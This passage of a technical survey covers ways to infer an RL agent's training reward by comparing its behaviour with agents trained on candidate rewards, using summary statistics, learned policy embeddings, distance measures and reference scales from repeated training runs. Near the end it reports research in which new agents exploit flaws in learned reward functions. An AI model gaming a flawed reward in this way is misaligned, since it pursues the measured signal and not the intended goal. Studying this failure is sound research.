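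Scaling the statistics doesn't remove redundancy between them. For an agent that always reaches the red cross, the return is 1.1 minus a tenth of the episode length, so including both return and length counts the same information twice. The investigator can drop one, or replace the separate spreads with a covariance matrix, which accounts for statistics that vary together.

Each statistic added in the hope of approaching sufficiency is another condition that a simulation has to meet. Fearnhead and Prangle show that for a small tolerance $h$, the probability of accepting a draw from the prior shrinks in proportion to $h^d$, where $d$ is the number of statistics. If an agent has a one in ten chance of being close enough on each statistic, and the statistics are unrelated, it passes all three of three statistics once in 1,000 draws and all six of six once in a million. With three statistics,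 collecting 100 accepted agents would take 100,000 training runs.

The alternative is to loosen the tolerance, but to keep accepting 1% of the draws with six unrelated statistics, each must accept 46%, which makes even the informative ones nearly useless. Prangle (2015), in *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, calls this the curse of dimensionality and concludes that the statistics must be few as well as informative. In Fearnhead and Prangle's analysis, halving the error that ABC adds to an estimate takes about 2.4 times as many simulations with one statistic and 11 times as many with ten.

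### Statistics built by regression

Fearnhead and Prangle's solution is to let simulations decide which combination of measurements to use. If the aim is to estimate an unknown $\theta$ with the smallest squared error, they prove that the best statistic is the posterior mean $\mathbb{E}(\theta|y)$, the average value of $\theta$ given the data. This needs only one number per unknown, however much data there is. Nobody can calculate it exactly, but regression can approximate it:

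1. If the prior is very wide, run a rough ABC to find a plausible range for the unknowns.
2. Draw many values of $\theta$ from that range and simulate data for each.
3. Regress each unknown on a long list of measurements $f(y)$ taken from the simulated data.
4. Run ABC again with the fitted values as the statistics.

The regression in step 3 has the form

$$\theta_i=\beta_0+\beta\cdot f(y)+\text{error}$$

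Suppose the unknown is the size of a penalty on open squares. The investigator trains agents with various penalties and records fifty measurements of each agent, such as episode length, number of turns and time spent beside walls. The regression might give most of its weight to time beside walls and almost none to the number of turns. ABC then compares one fitted number instead of fifty measurements. The investigator uses a different random seed for each penalty, so measurements that vary only with the seed get small weights if there are enough training runs. In a football game, for example, an idle player's button presses would get little weight.

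Fearnhead and Prangle give two reasons to continue with step 4 rather than stop at the regression's prediction for the target. ABC provides a distribution that expresses the remaining uncertainty, and for a small enough tolerance its estimate is at least as accurate as any other based on the same statistics. In examples ranging from queues to the spread of tuberculosis, their method compared favourably with hand-picked statistics given the same number of simulations. The first two steps took about half of the computing time. This is a lot of computation when each simulation is a training run, although the investigator can try other measurements on the recorded episodes without training more agents.

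Goals such as "red cross" and "any cross" are not numbers, so they have no posterior mean. *Semi-automatic selection of summary statistics for ABC model choice* (Prangle, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2013) adapts the approach to choosing between separate models. For a list of candidate rewards, the equivalent is to train a classifier to estimate the probability of each candidate from an agent's behaviour, and use these probabilities as the summary statistics.

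Summary statistics learned by a classifier capture only the differences between the simulated candidates. If the candidates are "red cross" and "blue cross", the classifier may learn to look at colour alone. A target that pursues red circles would then appear to match "red cross" perfectly. Fearnhead and Prangle noticed a related problem, that parameter values inside and outside the simulated range might produce the same statistic. They therefore excluded values outside the range from the final run. An investigator can restrict the candidates in this way, but not the target. Keeping some hand-picked statistics, such as the shape of the object reached, would expose this particular mistake.

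The investigator also still has to choose the measurements, and regression can't recover a pattern that none of them captures. Neural networks can instead learn statistics from the raw trajectories.

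## Learned embeddings of policies

A policy embedding is a fixed-length vector that an encoder $f$, usually a neural network, computes from recorded episodes or from the policy's own network. The distance between two policies is then the distance between their vectors:

$$D_f(\pi_T,\pi_C)=\lVert f(\pi_T)-f(\pi_C)\rVert_2$$

A distance between learned embeddings has the same form as a distance between summary statistics, but nobody has to specify the statistics. An encoder trained on raw moves can capture an agent's habit that nobody thought to measure, such as staying close to the walls.

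The investigator chooses a training objective instead of statistics, and the encoder keeps the differences that help with that objective. An encoder trained to reconstruct episodes has to keep most of the agent's route, while one trained to predict a score has to keep only what affects the score. An encoder trained to tell agents apart can use anything that varies between them, including behaviours that come from the random seed.

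### Encoders that reconstruct episodes

An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses an episode into a short vector $z$, and a decoder that tries to rebuild the episode from it. Kanervisto and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a distribution $q(z|\tau)$ instead of a single vector. The standard loss for a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|\tau)}\big[\ln p(\tau|z)\big]+KL\big(q(z|\tau)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

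The expectation measures the reconstruction error. The KL term grows as $q$ departs from a fixed Gaussian $p(z)$, which penalizes the encoder for any information it puts into the embedding. Kanervisto and colleagues encoded the states of each episode, drew one embedding per episode, and fitted a Gaussian to each policy's embeddings. Their distance between two policies is the sum of the KL divergences between the policies' Gaussians in both directions.

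A reconstruction loss weights every step equally. If two agents' paths differ only in the colour of the cross at the end, an encoder that omits the colour increases the loss only slightly, even though the colour is the best evidence of the goal.

A decoder may also ignore the embedding, a failure called posterior collapse. The decoder often receives the earlier states when it predicts the next one, and an agent that has moved right five times will probably move right again. If the earlier states are enough for a good reconstruction, the encoder can reduce the KL term to zero by giving every episode the same bell curve. All policies then have the same embedding apart from sampling noise, and the ranking of the candidates is arbitrary. Kanervisto and colleagues warned of this risk but attributed their encoder's weak results to the difficulty of predicting future states. To test for collapse,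 an investigator can give the decoder the embedding of another agent's episode. If the reconstruction gets no worse, the decoder isn't using the embedding.

### Encoders that tell agents apart

In *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder that turns each pair of an observation and an action into a vector and averages these vectors over an episode. A policy network receives this average and an observation from a different episode of the same agent, and predicts the agent's action. The loss is the negative log probability of the true action, as in behavioural cloning. Details specific to one episode, such as the layout of a maze, don't help to predict actions in another, so the encoder has to capture habits that persist between episodes. Averaging discards the order of the steps, so the embedding amounts to a set of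 learned feature counts.

Grover and colleagues combined this with a triplet loss, which compares the embeddings of a reference episode $r$, another episode $p$ by the same agent, and an episode $n$ by a different agent.

$$\ell=\Big(1+e^{\,\lVert r-n\rVert-\lVert r-p\rVert}\Big)^{-2}$$

The loss is 0.01 when two episodes from the same agent are 1 apart and another agent's episode is 3 away, and 0.78 when those distances are swapped. Training therefore pulls each agent's episodes together and pushes other agents' episodes away. The distance between two policies is the average Euclidean distance between their episodes' embeddings.

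An agent's own episodes also vary, so the researchers divided the average distance between embeddings of the same agent's episodes by the average distance between embeddings of different agents' episodes. A ratio of 1 would mean that the embedding does not show which agent produced an episode. For simulated wrestling robots, the ratio was 0.22 for agents in the encoder's training set and 0.21 for new agents. In a game where one agent directs another to a landmark, it was 0.54 for training agents and 0.85 for new ones.

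A classifier given two wrestlers' embeddings predicted whether a match would end in a win, loss or draw with 73% accuracy for familiar agents, but only 56% for new ones. New agents still formed tight clusters, but the clusters' positions were less predictive of how the agents would fare.

A more serious drawback of the triplet loss for inferring goals is that it pushes apart the embeddings of agents trained on the same reward from different seeds, which magnifies training noise. *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) aims for embeddings that reflect an agent's role but not its identity, and pulls together the embeddings of agents in the same cluster. For goal inference, we can cluster agents by candidate reward, so that two episodes count as similar if their agents trained on the same reward, whatever the seed. This requires several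 training runs per candidate.

### Reading a policy from its actions in a few states

An investigator who can query the policies doesn't need episodes to embed them. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (Harb, Schaul and colleagues, 2020) fed each policy the same small set of inputs, called probe states, and concatenated the resulting action probabilities. In a pole-balancing task with two actions, 20 probe states gave a "fingerprint" of 40 numbers. Another network took the fingerprint as input and predicted the distribution of the policy's returns over a set of equal ranges. The loss was the KL divergence from the observed distribution to the predicted one. The probe states started as random noise. Training adjusted them along with the network's weights, moving them towards inputs where a policy's action is most informative about its return.

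Harb and colleagues used fingerprints to search for better policies and did not define a distance between them, but the obvious choice is Euclidean distance. This is a form of action agreement in which the states are learned. In the doorway maze, a probe state in front of the doorway would make the predicted returns much more accurate, so training should tend to produce one there. A few states can be enough for simple tasks. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) reports that a policy could learn optimal behaviour in two simulated locomotion tasks from how to act in just three learned states for one task and five for the other. It also acknowledges that different policies may need different probe states.

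Comparing weights directly would be a poor substitute for comparing fingerprints. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) points out that many settings of the weights compute the same function. When Harb and colleagues gave their network the raw weights of multi-layer policies, their search for better policies failed, but with fingerprints it found near-optimal ones. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) applies fingerprinting to networks that output action values. For goal inference, those values would need rescaling, because they double when the reward doubles.

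Fingerprints also assign distance zero to any two policies that agree on all the probe states, whatever the policies do elsewhere. The reward used in training determines which states are probed. If that reward is "+1 at a red cross", agents that seek blue crosses and agents that seek circles both score badly, and the loss doesn't require their fingerprints to differ. The network could instead predict returns under every candidate reward, which would take little extra work because the investigator can score the same recorded episodes on each reward.

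### Distributions of embedded episodes

Averaging a policy's episodes into one vector hides how they vary. For example, average object counts don't distinguish the agent that collects mixed pairs from the one that collects matching pairs. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2019) preserves this variation by representing a policy as a distribution of embedded episodes. A map $\Phi$ turns each episode into a point, such as its final state, its list of actions or its total reward, and the distance between two policies is the Wasserstein distance between their distributions of points. If $\Phi$ counts the red and blue objects collected, the mixed-pair collector's episodes all map to (1, 1) and the matching-pair collector's map to (2, 0) or (0, 2), so the distance is $\sqrt2$.

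Pacchiano and colleagues chose $\Phi$ by hand and learned the comparison. They trained two scoring functions, $\lambda_T$ for the target's episodes and $\lambda_C$ for the agent's, to make this difference as large as possible:

$$D\approx\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_T}\big[\lambda_T(\Phi(\tau))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_C}\big[\lambda_C(\Phi(\tau))\big]$$

A penalty applies wherever two points' scores differ by more than the distance between the points. The target's scoring function ends up highest for episodes that the target produces often and the agent produces rarely. An investigator can therefore find the episodes responsible for a large distance and judge whether they are related to the goal.

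The method uses a smoothed Wasserstein distance to reduce computation. With smoothing, the distance between a policy and itself is above zero whenever its episodes vary, so the raw values need a baseline. Kanervisto and colleagues also objected that it is unclear how the choice of $\Phi$ affects the results. For example, if $\Phi$ is the final state, the route to a cross has no effect on the distance. One could use a trained encoder as $\Phi$, but the encoder's objective would then determine what the distance leaves out.

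### Same actions, same transitions, same values

Zhang and colleagues sorted embeddings by which policies they treat as the same. They defined three levels of equivalence, each of which must hold in every state. The transition level uses the probability of each next state under a policy:

$$P^{\pi}(s'|s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a)$$

| What two policies share | What the distance compares | Rewards that the level would confuse |
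|---|---|---|
| Actions, $\pi(a\mid s)$ | Action distributions | Rewards that produce the same policy, such as a reward and its double |
| Transitions, $P^{\pi}(s'\mid s)$ | Distributions of the next state | Also rewards for different actions with the same effect |
| Values, $V^{\pi}(s)$ | Distributions of the return | Also rewards whose agents score equally well on the reward used to compute values |

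In the top left corner of the maze, for example, moving up and moving left both leave the agent where it is. Giving one agent a bonus for pushing up there and another a bonus for pushing left would produce different actions but the same transitions. At the value level, suppose the return is 1 for ending on a cross of either colour and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for time. Agents that seek red crosses and agents that seek blue crosses then have a value of 1 from every square, so comparing values does not distinguish them.

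Zhang and colleagues state as a theorem that policies with the same actions have the same transitions, and that policies with the same transitions have the same values. The formula above shows why matching actions give matching transitions. The second claim requires rewards that depend only on states. If pressing a useless button reduces the reward by 0.1, an agent that presses it and one that doesn't can have the same transitions but different values.

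In small grid worlds, the transition distance separated the policies at every level of randomness the researchers tried. The value distance missed the difference between two distinct policies with the same outcome and quickly became uninformative as randomness grew. The researchers recommend comparing transitions in general, though not for every problem. This also seems reasonable for inferring goals if none of the candidates rewards an action for its own sake. Comparing values has the advantage of ignoring which of several equally short routes a policy takes, but computing them requires a known reward.

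To build one of these levels into an embedding, Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder to reproduce the chosen distance $d$, with a scale factor $\eta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\pi'}\Big[\big(\lVert f(\pi)-f(\pi')\rVert_2-\eta\,d(\pi,\pi')\big)^2\Big]$$

An encoder can be trained to map the weights of policy networks to embeddings, so that distances between embeddings match the behavioural distances between policies. The investigator then knows which differences the embedding should preserve, and the encoder can embed a new agent without running it. However, the behavioural distances must be computed first to train the encoder, which only approximates them. For one target and a short list of candidates, computing the distances directly is simpler.

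### Random features in place of training

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, embed policies without training an encoder. They wanted to search for many different policies without specifying in advance how the policies should differ. Their method writes each state-action pair as a vector $x$ with $d$ entries and turns it into $D$ numbers:

$$\phi(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\big[\cos(w_1\cdot x+b_1),\dots,\cos(w_D\cdot x+b_D)\big]$$

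The vectors $w_i$ come from a normal distribution and the offsets $b_i$ from a uniform one, and both stay fixed afterwards. The product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)$ approximates a Gaussian kernel. The distance between $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, the averages of $\phi$ over two policies' visitation distributions, therefore approximates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between those distributions.

Their theorem says how good the approximation is. With $n$ independent samples from each visitation distribution and a positive constant $c$,

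$$\Pr\Big[\big|\lVert\phi_1-\phi_2\rVert-MMD\big|\ge\tfrac34\varepsilon\Big]\le 2e^{-nc\varepsilon^2}+O\Big(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2}e^{-D\varepsilon^2/(64(d+2))}\Big)+6e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$$

The bound goes to zero as $n$ and $D$ grow, and $D$ has to grow only in proportion to $d$. But with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the last term falls to 0.05 only at about 3,800 samples. For ten-dimensional vectors, the exponential that contains $D$ falls to 0.05 only at about 230,000 features. The theorem shows that the method converges, but the bound is too loose to be useful for choosing $D$.

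Independent samples are also expensive, since each episode supplies only one state-action pair. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis therefore use every step of each episode up to a last step $T$:

$$\psi^\pi=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\phi(s_t^j,a_t^j)$$

They report that the error of this version also falls exponentially with $n$ and $D$. However, it leaves out the steps after $T$, which have a total weight of $\gamma^{T+1}$ in the visitation distribution, and adding episodes or features does not recover them. Since the length of $\phi$ is at most $\sqrt2$, leaving them out can change the distance by up to $2\sqrt2\,\gamma^{T+1}$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is about 0.0001 for $T=1000$ but 0.38 for $T=200$, compared with a maximum MMD of 1.41.

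Truncation matters most when episodes end at the goal. In a ten-move episode, the steps up to and including the cross have a total weight of 0.105, of which the cross has 0.009. If two agents differ only in the colour of the cross they reach, their embeddings are at most 0.013 apart. Under the earlier convention that an agent stays on the object it reached, the distance can be as large as 1.28.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested AutoQD on six simulated control tasks, with three seeds each. One of their scores adds up the returns of the best policy found for each hand-defined type of behaviour. AutoQD had the highest score on all six tasks. On a four-legged robot it scored 3.6 million, while two autoencoder-based methods scored 56,000 and 192,000. These results suggest that the embedding responds to differences people would recognise, although higher returns also raise the score.

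But random features can't ignore incidental differences. On one task, AutoQD found many policies that slid forward through subtle joint movements. Such variety is useful when searching for new behaviours, but it would be noise when comparing agents trained on the same reward. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suggest inverse reinforcement learning as a possible use of their embeddings, but they don't test it.

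### Classifiers as distances

A classifier can replace both the embedding and the formula for comparing vectors. The investigator trains it to tell the target's episodes from those of one candidate-trained agent, then measures its accuracy on episodes it has not seen. Michael Gutmann and colleagues proposed this accuracy as a distance for approximate Bayesian computation. With equal numbers of episodes from each policy, the best possible accuracy is

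$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\sum_\tau\max\big(p(\tau|\pi_T),\,p(\tau|\pi_C)\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,TV$$

where $TV$ is the total variation between the two distributions of episodes. An accuracy of 0.5 means that the classifier found no difference, and twice the accuracy minus one is an estimate of the total variation. Kanervisto and colleagues' discriminators judge single states, whereas a classifier of whole episodes can also use the order of events.

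However, small differences accumulate over an episode. At the fork where the target goes left with probability 0.9 and the agent with probability 0.6, the best accuracy a classifier can achieve from a single choice is 0.65. Over twenty such forks, it rises to 0.95. When every candidate-trained agent has some quirk that the target lacks, all the accuracies approach 1 and can no longer be used to rank the candidates. Giving the classifier only some of the data, such as the objects reached, prevents this, but the investigator is then again choosing statistics by hand.

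### Networks that predict the reward

Neural posterior estimation drops the distance as well. Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models*, use it to infer the parameters of simulated economies. With rewards as the unknowns, it would run:

1. Draw many candidate rewards $\theta_i$ from the prior.
2. Train an agent on each and record its episodes $x_i$.
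3. Train a network $q(\theta|x)$ to minimise $-\sum_i\ln q(\theta_i|x_i)$.
4. Give the network the target's episodes and read off a probability for each reward.

With enough data and a flexible network, the loss is lowest when $q$ equals the true posterior. If the unknown is a number, such as the size of a penalty, the network is usually a normalising flow, which turns a simple distribution into a complicated one through a chain of invertible steps. If the unknown is one of a short list of goals, the kind of classifier described earlier for building summary statistics is enough. This method needs no threshold and uses every training run, including those that rejection would discard. Once the network is trained, it can be applied to further targets without training more agents.

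Generating the data still takes a lot of computation when every data point is a training run. Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, reduced the number of simulations needed by training a second flow to generate artificial data. One network learned to summarise simulated time series by predicting their parameters, and the second flow then produced artificial summaries for any parameters. In two settings of a model of asset prices, this came closer to the true posterior on average than the standard method, with 90% fewer simulations. The results varied with the mix of real and artificial data. Applying the method to rewards would be harder, because the artificial summaries would have to reproduce the differences between training runs as well as the effect of the reward.

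### Targets unlike the training agents

A trained network produces an output even for a target unlike every agent it was trained on. A target that seeks red circles may look like one that seeks red crosses, as with summary statistics built by a classifier. In neural posterior estimation, the network might then give "red cross" a probability of 0.95, with no distance to show that the match is poor.

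Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 how large such errors can be. They trained embeddings on a fifth of the policies saved during training runs on two control tasks and used them to predict the returns of the other policies. When the training policies came from the whole range of skill, the prediction errors for the three levels of equivalence were between 0.0014 and 0.0046. When the training policies were the least skilled fifth, the errors were 29 to 91 times as large. Embeddings based on values did best, probably because the task was to predict values. The experiments varied only the agents' skill, and a new goal could be a bigger change.

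The encoder's training data can include the target's episodes if the loss needs no reward labels, as in reconstruction and Grover and colleagues' action prediction. A triplet loss, however, would push the target's embedding away from every candidate's, including the correct candidate's, because it would count the target as a separate agent. Neural posterior estimation can't train on the target's episodes because their reward is unknown.

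Zhang, Li and Tang adapt posterior estimators by retraining an existing network on a limited number of simulations from the new setting. This often recovered the main features of the posterior, although none of their four methods was best in every case. Retraining requires a simulator of the new setting. For an unknown policy, that would mean knowing how the policy was trained.

### Traces of the training algorithm

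An encoder may also separate agents by how they were trained. Kanervisto and colleagues plotted supervectors, their embeddings of visited states, for policies saved during training with four algorithms. PPO left long "worms" on the more complicated tasks, because it limits how far each update can change the policy. Another gradient method, A2C, left small clouds, and two evolutionary algorithms covered wide areas. All the policies for a given task had the same reward, so differences in goals can't explain these patterns. But the patterns describe whole training runs, so they are weaker evidence that a single finished policy reveals its algorithm.

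Learned embeddings can point to the wrong goal when the training algorithm varies along with the reward. Suppose the "red cross" agents are trained with PPO and the "any cross" agents with A2C. An encoder trained to separate the two groups can do so from differences between the algorithms, and may then place a PPO-trained target that seeks any cross among the "red cross" agents. If all the candidates share one algorithm and the target was trained with another, the difference in algorithm adds to every distance. The ranking of candidates may stay the same, but a classifier trained to tell the target from each candidate's agents could reach an accuracy near 1 in every case.

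The best way to keep the encoder from relying on habits that depend on the training algorithm is to train agents on each candidate reward with several algorithms and seeds, and to count agents as similar whenever they share a reward. To check that this worked, the investigator can leave one algorithm's agents out of the encoder's training data and see whether the encoder still places them nearest to other agents with the same reward.

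## When a distance is small enough to count as a match

Even an agent trained on exactly the right reward will behave somewhat differently from the target. Whether a distance of 0.2 counts as a good match therefore depends on how much difference to expect from such an agent. This difference has three causes.

| Cause | How to measure it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite samples: the investigator sees only some episodes | Compare two batches of episodes from one agent | More episodes |
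| Training noise: every seed produces a different agent | Compare agents trained on the same reward with different seeds | More consistent training, though only for the new agents |
| Training set-up: the target had another algorithm, network or history | Compare agents trained on the same reward in different set-ups | Copying the target's set-up, if anyone knows it |

### Sampling bias

Suppose two copies of one policy spend their time evenly over 100 squares, and an observer records 100 independent visits from each. The true total variation between the two visitation distributions is zero, but the measured value averages about 0.52. About 37 squares are missing from each sample by chance, and most of those appear in the other sample. Total variation can't be negative, so these errors add up instead of cancelling.

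With 1,000 visits from each copy, the average falls to 0.18, and with 10,000 to 0.06. Once every square has a fair number of visits, the average for $S$ equally likely states and $n$ visits is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{S}{\pi n}}$$

Getting the sampling error in the distance below 0.05 for 100 squares takes about 12,700 visits per agent. In *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance*, Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017) prove that comparing raw frequencies gives a worst-case error of order $\sqrt{S/n}$ for $S$ states and $n$ visits, so the visits have to far outnumber the states. They also construct an estimator that does roughly as well with $n$ visits as raw frequencies do with $n\ln n$. At 1,000 visits, that is like having about seven times as many, ignoring constant factors.

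The bias also makes bad candidates harder to tell from good ones. If the target visits all 100 squares evenly and an agent visits only half of them, the true distance is 0.5. With 100 recorded visits each, the measured distance averages about 0.63, compared with 0.52 for an exact copy of the target. The gap between the two candidates shrinks from 0.5 to 0.11, while chance moves each measurement by about 0.04.

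The simplest remedy is to collect two batches of episodes from the target and use the distance between them as the zero point. Both batches should be as large as those in the real comparison, because smaller batches have a larger bias. They should also consist of whole episodes, because an agent's next square is always close to its present one, and 100 consecutive steps therefore carry less information than 100 independent visits. The bias is much smaller for coarse statistics. For example, if an episode has three equally likely outcomes, two batches of 100 episodes from the same policy differ by only about 0.08.

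### How much behaviour varies between seeds

Collecting more episodes doesn't reduce training noise. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite several earlier studies in which agents with similar returns still behaved differently. They measure the problem by the expected distance between two independent runs of one training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$:

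$$\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{A})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(i)},\pi^{(j)}\sim\mathcal{A}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[D\big(\pi^{(i)}(\cdot|s),\pi^{(j)}(\cdot|s)\big)\big]\Big]$$

The state weighting $\mu$ is the average visitation distribution over runs, so every state that the algorithm's agents tend to visit counts.

Their remedy uses an entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting randomly. The bonus draws all runs towards the same uniform policy and therefore towards each other. If two runs' estimates of future reward differ by at most $\kappa$ times the strength of the bonus, the KL divergence between their policies in that state is provably at most $2\kappa$. For example, if the estimates differ by 0.1 and the strength is 1, the divergence is at most 0.2. A single run doesn't have access to the others' estimates, so each run trains two estimators and adjusts the bonus according to how much they differ.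 On 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the divergence between runs by up to a factor of about 100 while keeping performance competitive, though learning took somewhat more experience.

Training the candidates this way would make them easier to tell apart. But if the target's developers used an ordinary algorithm, the target would still have its own quirks, so it might lie outside the narrow spread of the agents trained on the right reward.

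In some experiments, the seed affects behaviour more than the reward does. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three seeds each. One behavioural statistic, the dependence gap, was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the accuracy runs and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 for the faithfulness runs. If the third accuracy run were the target, it would match one faithfulness run exactly. Its average distance would be 0.026 from the three faithfulness runs and 0.122 from the other two accuracy runs, so an investigator using this statistic would infer the wrong reward.

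Seeds can also affect one part of behaviour and not another. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained policies to imitate people and tested them on a low-cost robot arm. To separate sampling noise from training noise, it tested some networks twice on the same ten placements and compared networks trained from different seeds. For a policy called ACT, results varied little more between seeds than between repeated tests of one network. For SmolVLA, the seed seemed to affect mainly whether the arm started moving. After training on 50 demonstrations, the arm failed to start in 1, 0, 5 and 2 of ten trials for the four seeds. The samples are small and the policies were trained by imitation rather than on rewards, but the results suggest measuring training noise separately for each statistic.

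### Differences in how the target was trained

Training more agents in the same way doesn't reveal an error in the training set-up, because every new agent is trained with the same error. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated a version of this problem. An observer watched a demonstrator in a five-by-five grid and assigned probabilities to 25 possible rewards, starting at 4% each. Some demonstrators followed a fixed policy, while others were still learning. When the observer assumed the wrong kind of demonstrator, the probability it assigned to the true reward was barely above 4% after 181 trajectories.

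An observer that knew the demonstrator was learning, but misjudged a parameter of the learning rule, usually gave the true reward a much higher probability. For one demonstrator, whose parameter was 0.5, the true reward got at least 20% for every assumed value from 0 to 0.8. These observers calculated likelihoods from a learner's changing behaviour, so the numbers don't carry over to distances from a finished policy, but they suggest that getting the kind of training right matters more than getting every setting right. The hardest case is probably a target that kept a goal from an earlier training stage, because agents trained only on the final reward would never acquire it.

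If the investigator doesn't know how the policy was trained, they can train agents on each candidate reward with several algorithms, as when building an encoder. This widens the spread of behaviour expected under each reward, so more rewards will fit. But the investigator is less likely to reject the right reward only because its agents were trained with a different algorithm from the policy's.

### A reference scale from repeated runs

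The distances among agents trained on one reward show how far apart two agents with the same reward usually are. An investigator can build this reference scale in four steps:

1. Train several agents on each candidate reward with different seeds.
2. Run them and the target in the same test mazes, for the same number of episodes.
3. Measure the distance between every two agents trained on the same reward.
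4. Measure the target's distance to each agent, and see whether it lies within that spread.

Suppose each test maze has a red and a blue cross at equal distances from the agent's start, and the statistic is the share of mazes in which an agent reaches the red cross first. The target's share is 0.85. The candidates are "red cross", "any cross" and "mostly red", which gives a reward of 1 for a red cross and 0.9 for a blue one. The table lists five hypothetical runs for each candidate, along with its mean, median and smallest distance to the target.

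| Candidate | Shares in the five runs | Mean | Median | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.40, 0.79, 0.88, 0.91, 0.95 | 0.14 | **0.06** | 0.03 |
| Any cross | 0.15, 0.35, 0.50, 0.68, 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.35 | **0.01** |
| Mostly red | 0.71, 0.72, 0.73, 0.74, 0.75 | **0.12** | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The two scores give different best matches. "Mostly red" has the best mean because one "red cross" agent usually ran out of time. "Any cross" has the best single run because its agents' choice of colour depends on the seed, so one of them is likely to be close to almost any target. This advantage grows with the number of runs, so the best run is a fair score only if every candidate has the same number.

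Up to two bad runs out of five have little effect on the median, but it fails when the right reward allows several solutions. If only two of five agents pass a wall on the same side as the target, the five distances might be 0.05, 0.05, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The median is then 0.9 even though the reward is right, so the smallest distance is the better measure here.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, a compromise that Agarwal and colleagues proposed for comparing algorithms. It discards the top and bottom quarter of runs and averages the rest. With five runs, it drops the highest and the lowest, which gives 0.07 for "red cross", 0.12 for "mostly red" and 0.34 for "any cross". But five runs are unreliable whichever average is used. According to the survey, Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing algorithms by point estimates from five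 runs per task on a set of Atari games had a false-positive rate above 50%.

The reference scale adds information that these scores lack. The next table leaves out the "red cross" agent that kept running out of time.

| Candidate | Mean distance among its own agents | Target's mean distance to them |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Any cross | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Mostly red | 0.02 | 0.12 |

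The target is six times as far from the "mostly red" agents as they are from each other, so "mostly red" is a poor explanation, even though it had the lowest mean distance. The other two rewards remain possible. "Any cross" passes because its agents vary so much that nearly any target would fit among them. The reference scale can rule out a reward, but it doesn't show which of the remaining rewards is more probable.

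Five runs are also too few for a strict test. If the target came from the same training process as $k$ agents, each of the $k+1$ policies would be equally likely to have the largest average distance to the rest. With five agents trained on the right reward, the target would therefore be the farthest from the rest one time in six. Reducing this chance to one in twenty takes 19 agents per reward.

### Failed training

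Some agents behave differently from the target only because they did not learn to score well on the reward they were trained on. A large distance between such an agent and the target is not evidence against that reward, so the investigator should check how well each agent scores on its own reward before comparing its behaviour with the target's.

If the target scores higher on a candidate reward than the agents trained on that reward, training missed a better policy. In Brown and Young's maze, for instance, training has clearly failed if an agent trained on "anything red" averages −12 and the target averages −0.3 on the same reward. The remedy is to train longer, tune the algorithm or try another one. Starting from the target's weights would often help too, but it would bias the comparison, because the new agents would keep any of the target's habits that the reward neither encourages nor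 discourages.

Dropping failed runs makes sense when the target is clearly competent, since the comparison is then between policies that learned something. But the failure rate is also evidence about the target's reward, so it is worth recording how many runs failed. A reward that produces a competent agent in one run out of ten is a less likely origin for a competent target than a reward that works every time, unless the target's developers also trained many agents and kept the best.

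A reward can also fail to train new agents even when an agent trained while the reward was being learned behaves well. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using rewards learned from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. In their set-up, a network learns the reward while one agent, the sampler, trains on the network's current output and supplies new clips. The researchers then froze the reward and trained new agents, called relearners, from scratch. They generated the comparisons from a known reward, so they could score every agent on that reward.

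One experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, varied how long the sampler trained, with ten rewards learned for each setting and five relearners trained on each reward. Samplers with more training did better on the true reward, but their relearners did worse, probably because a skilled sampler produces mostly good behaviour. After 8 million training steps, nearly all the clips showed high-reward running, whereas after 1 million they covered the whole range of behaviour. A reward learned from the 8-million-step clips probably gave poor guidance to a new agent that could not yet run.

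A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with a wall across the middle and a gap two squares wide. The true reward favoured staying in one half, the inside. Samplers rarely went outside, so the reward network had little data on the outside squares and sometimes assigned them high rewards. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. Averaging five reward networks removed the problem, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler.

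In the grid, the researchers computed near-optimal policies directly, so the fault lay in the reward, not the training. Checking an agent's score on the learned reward therefore helps to distinguish the two. An agent that scores low failed to learn, while one that scores high but behaves strangely has probably exploited a flaw in the reward, in states that the original agent seldom visited.

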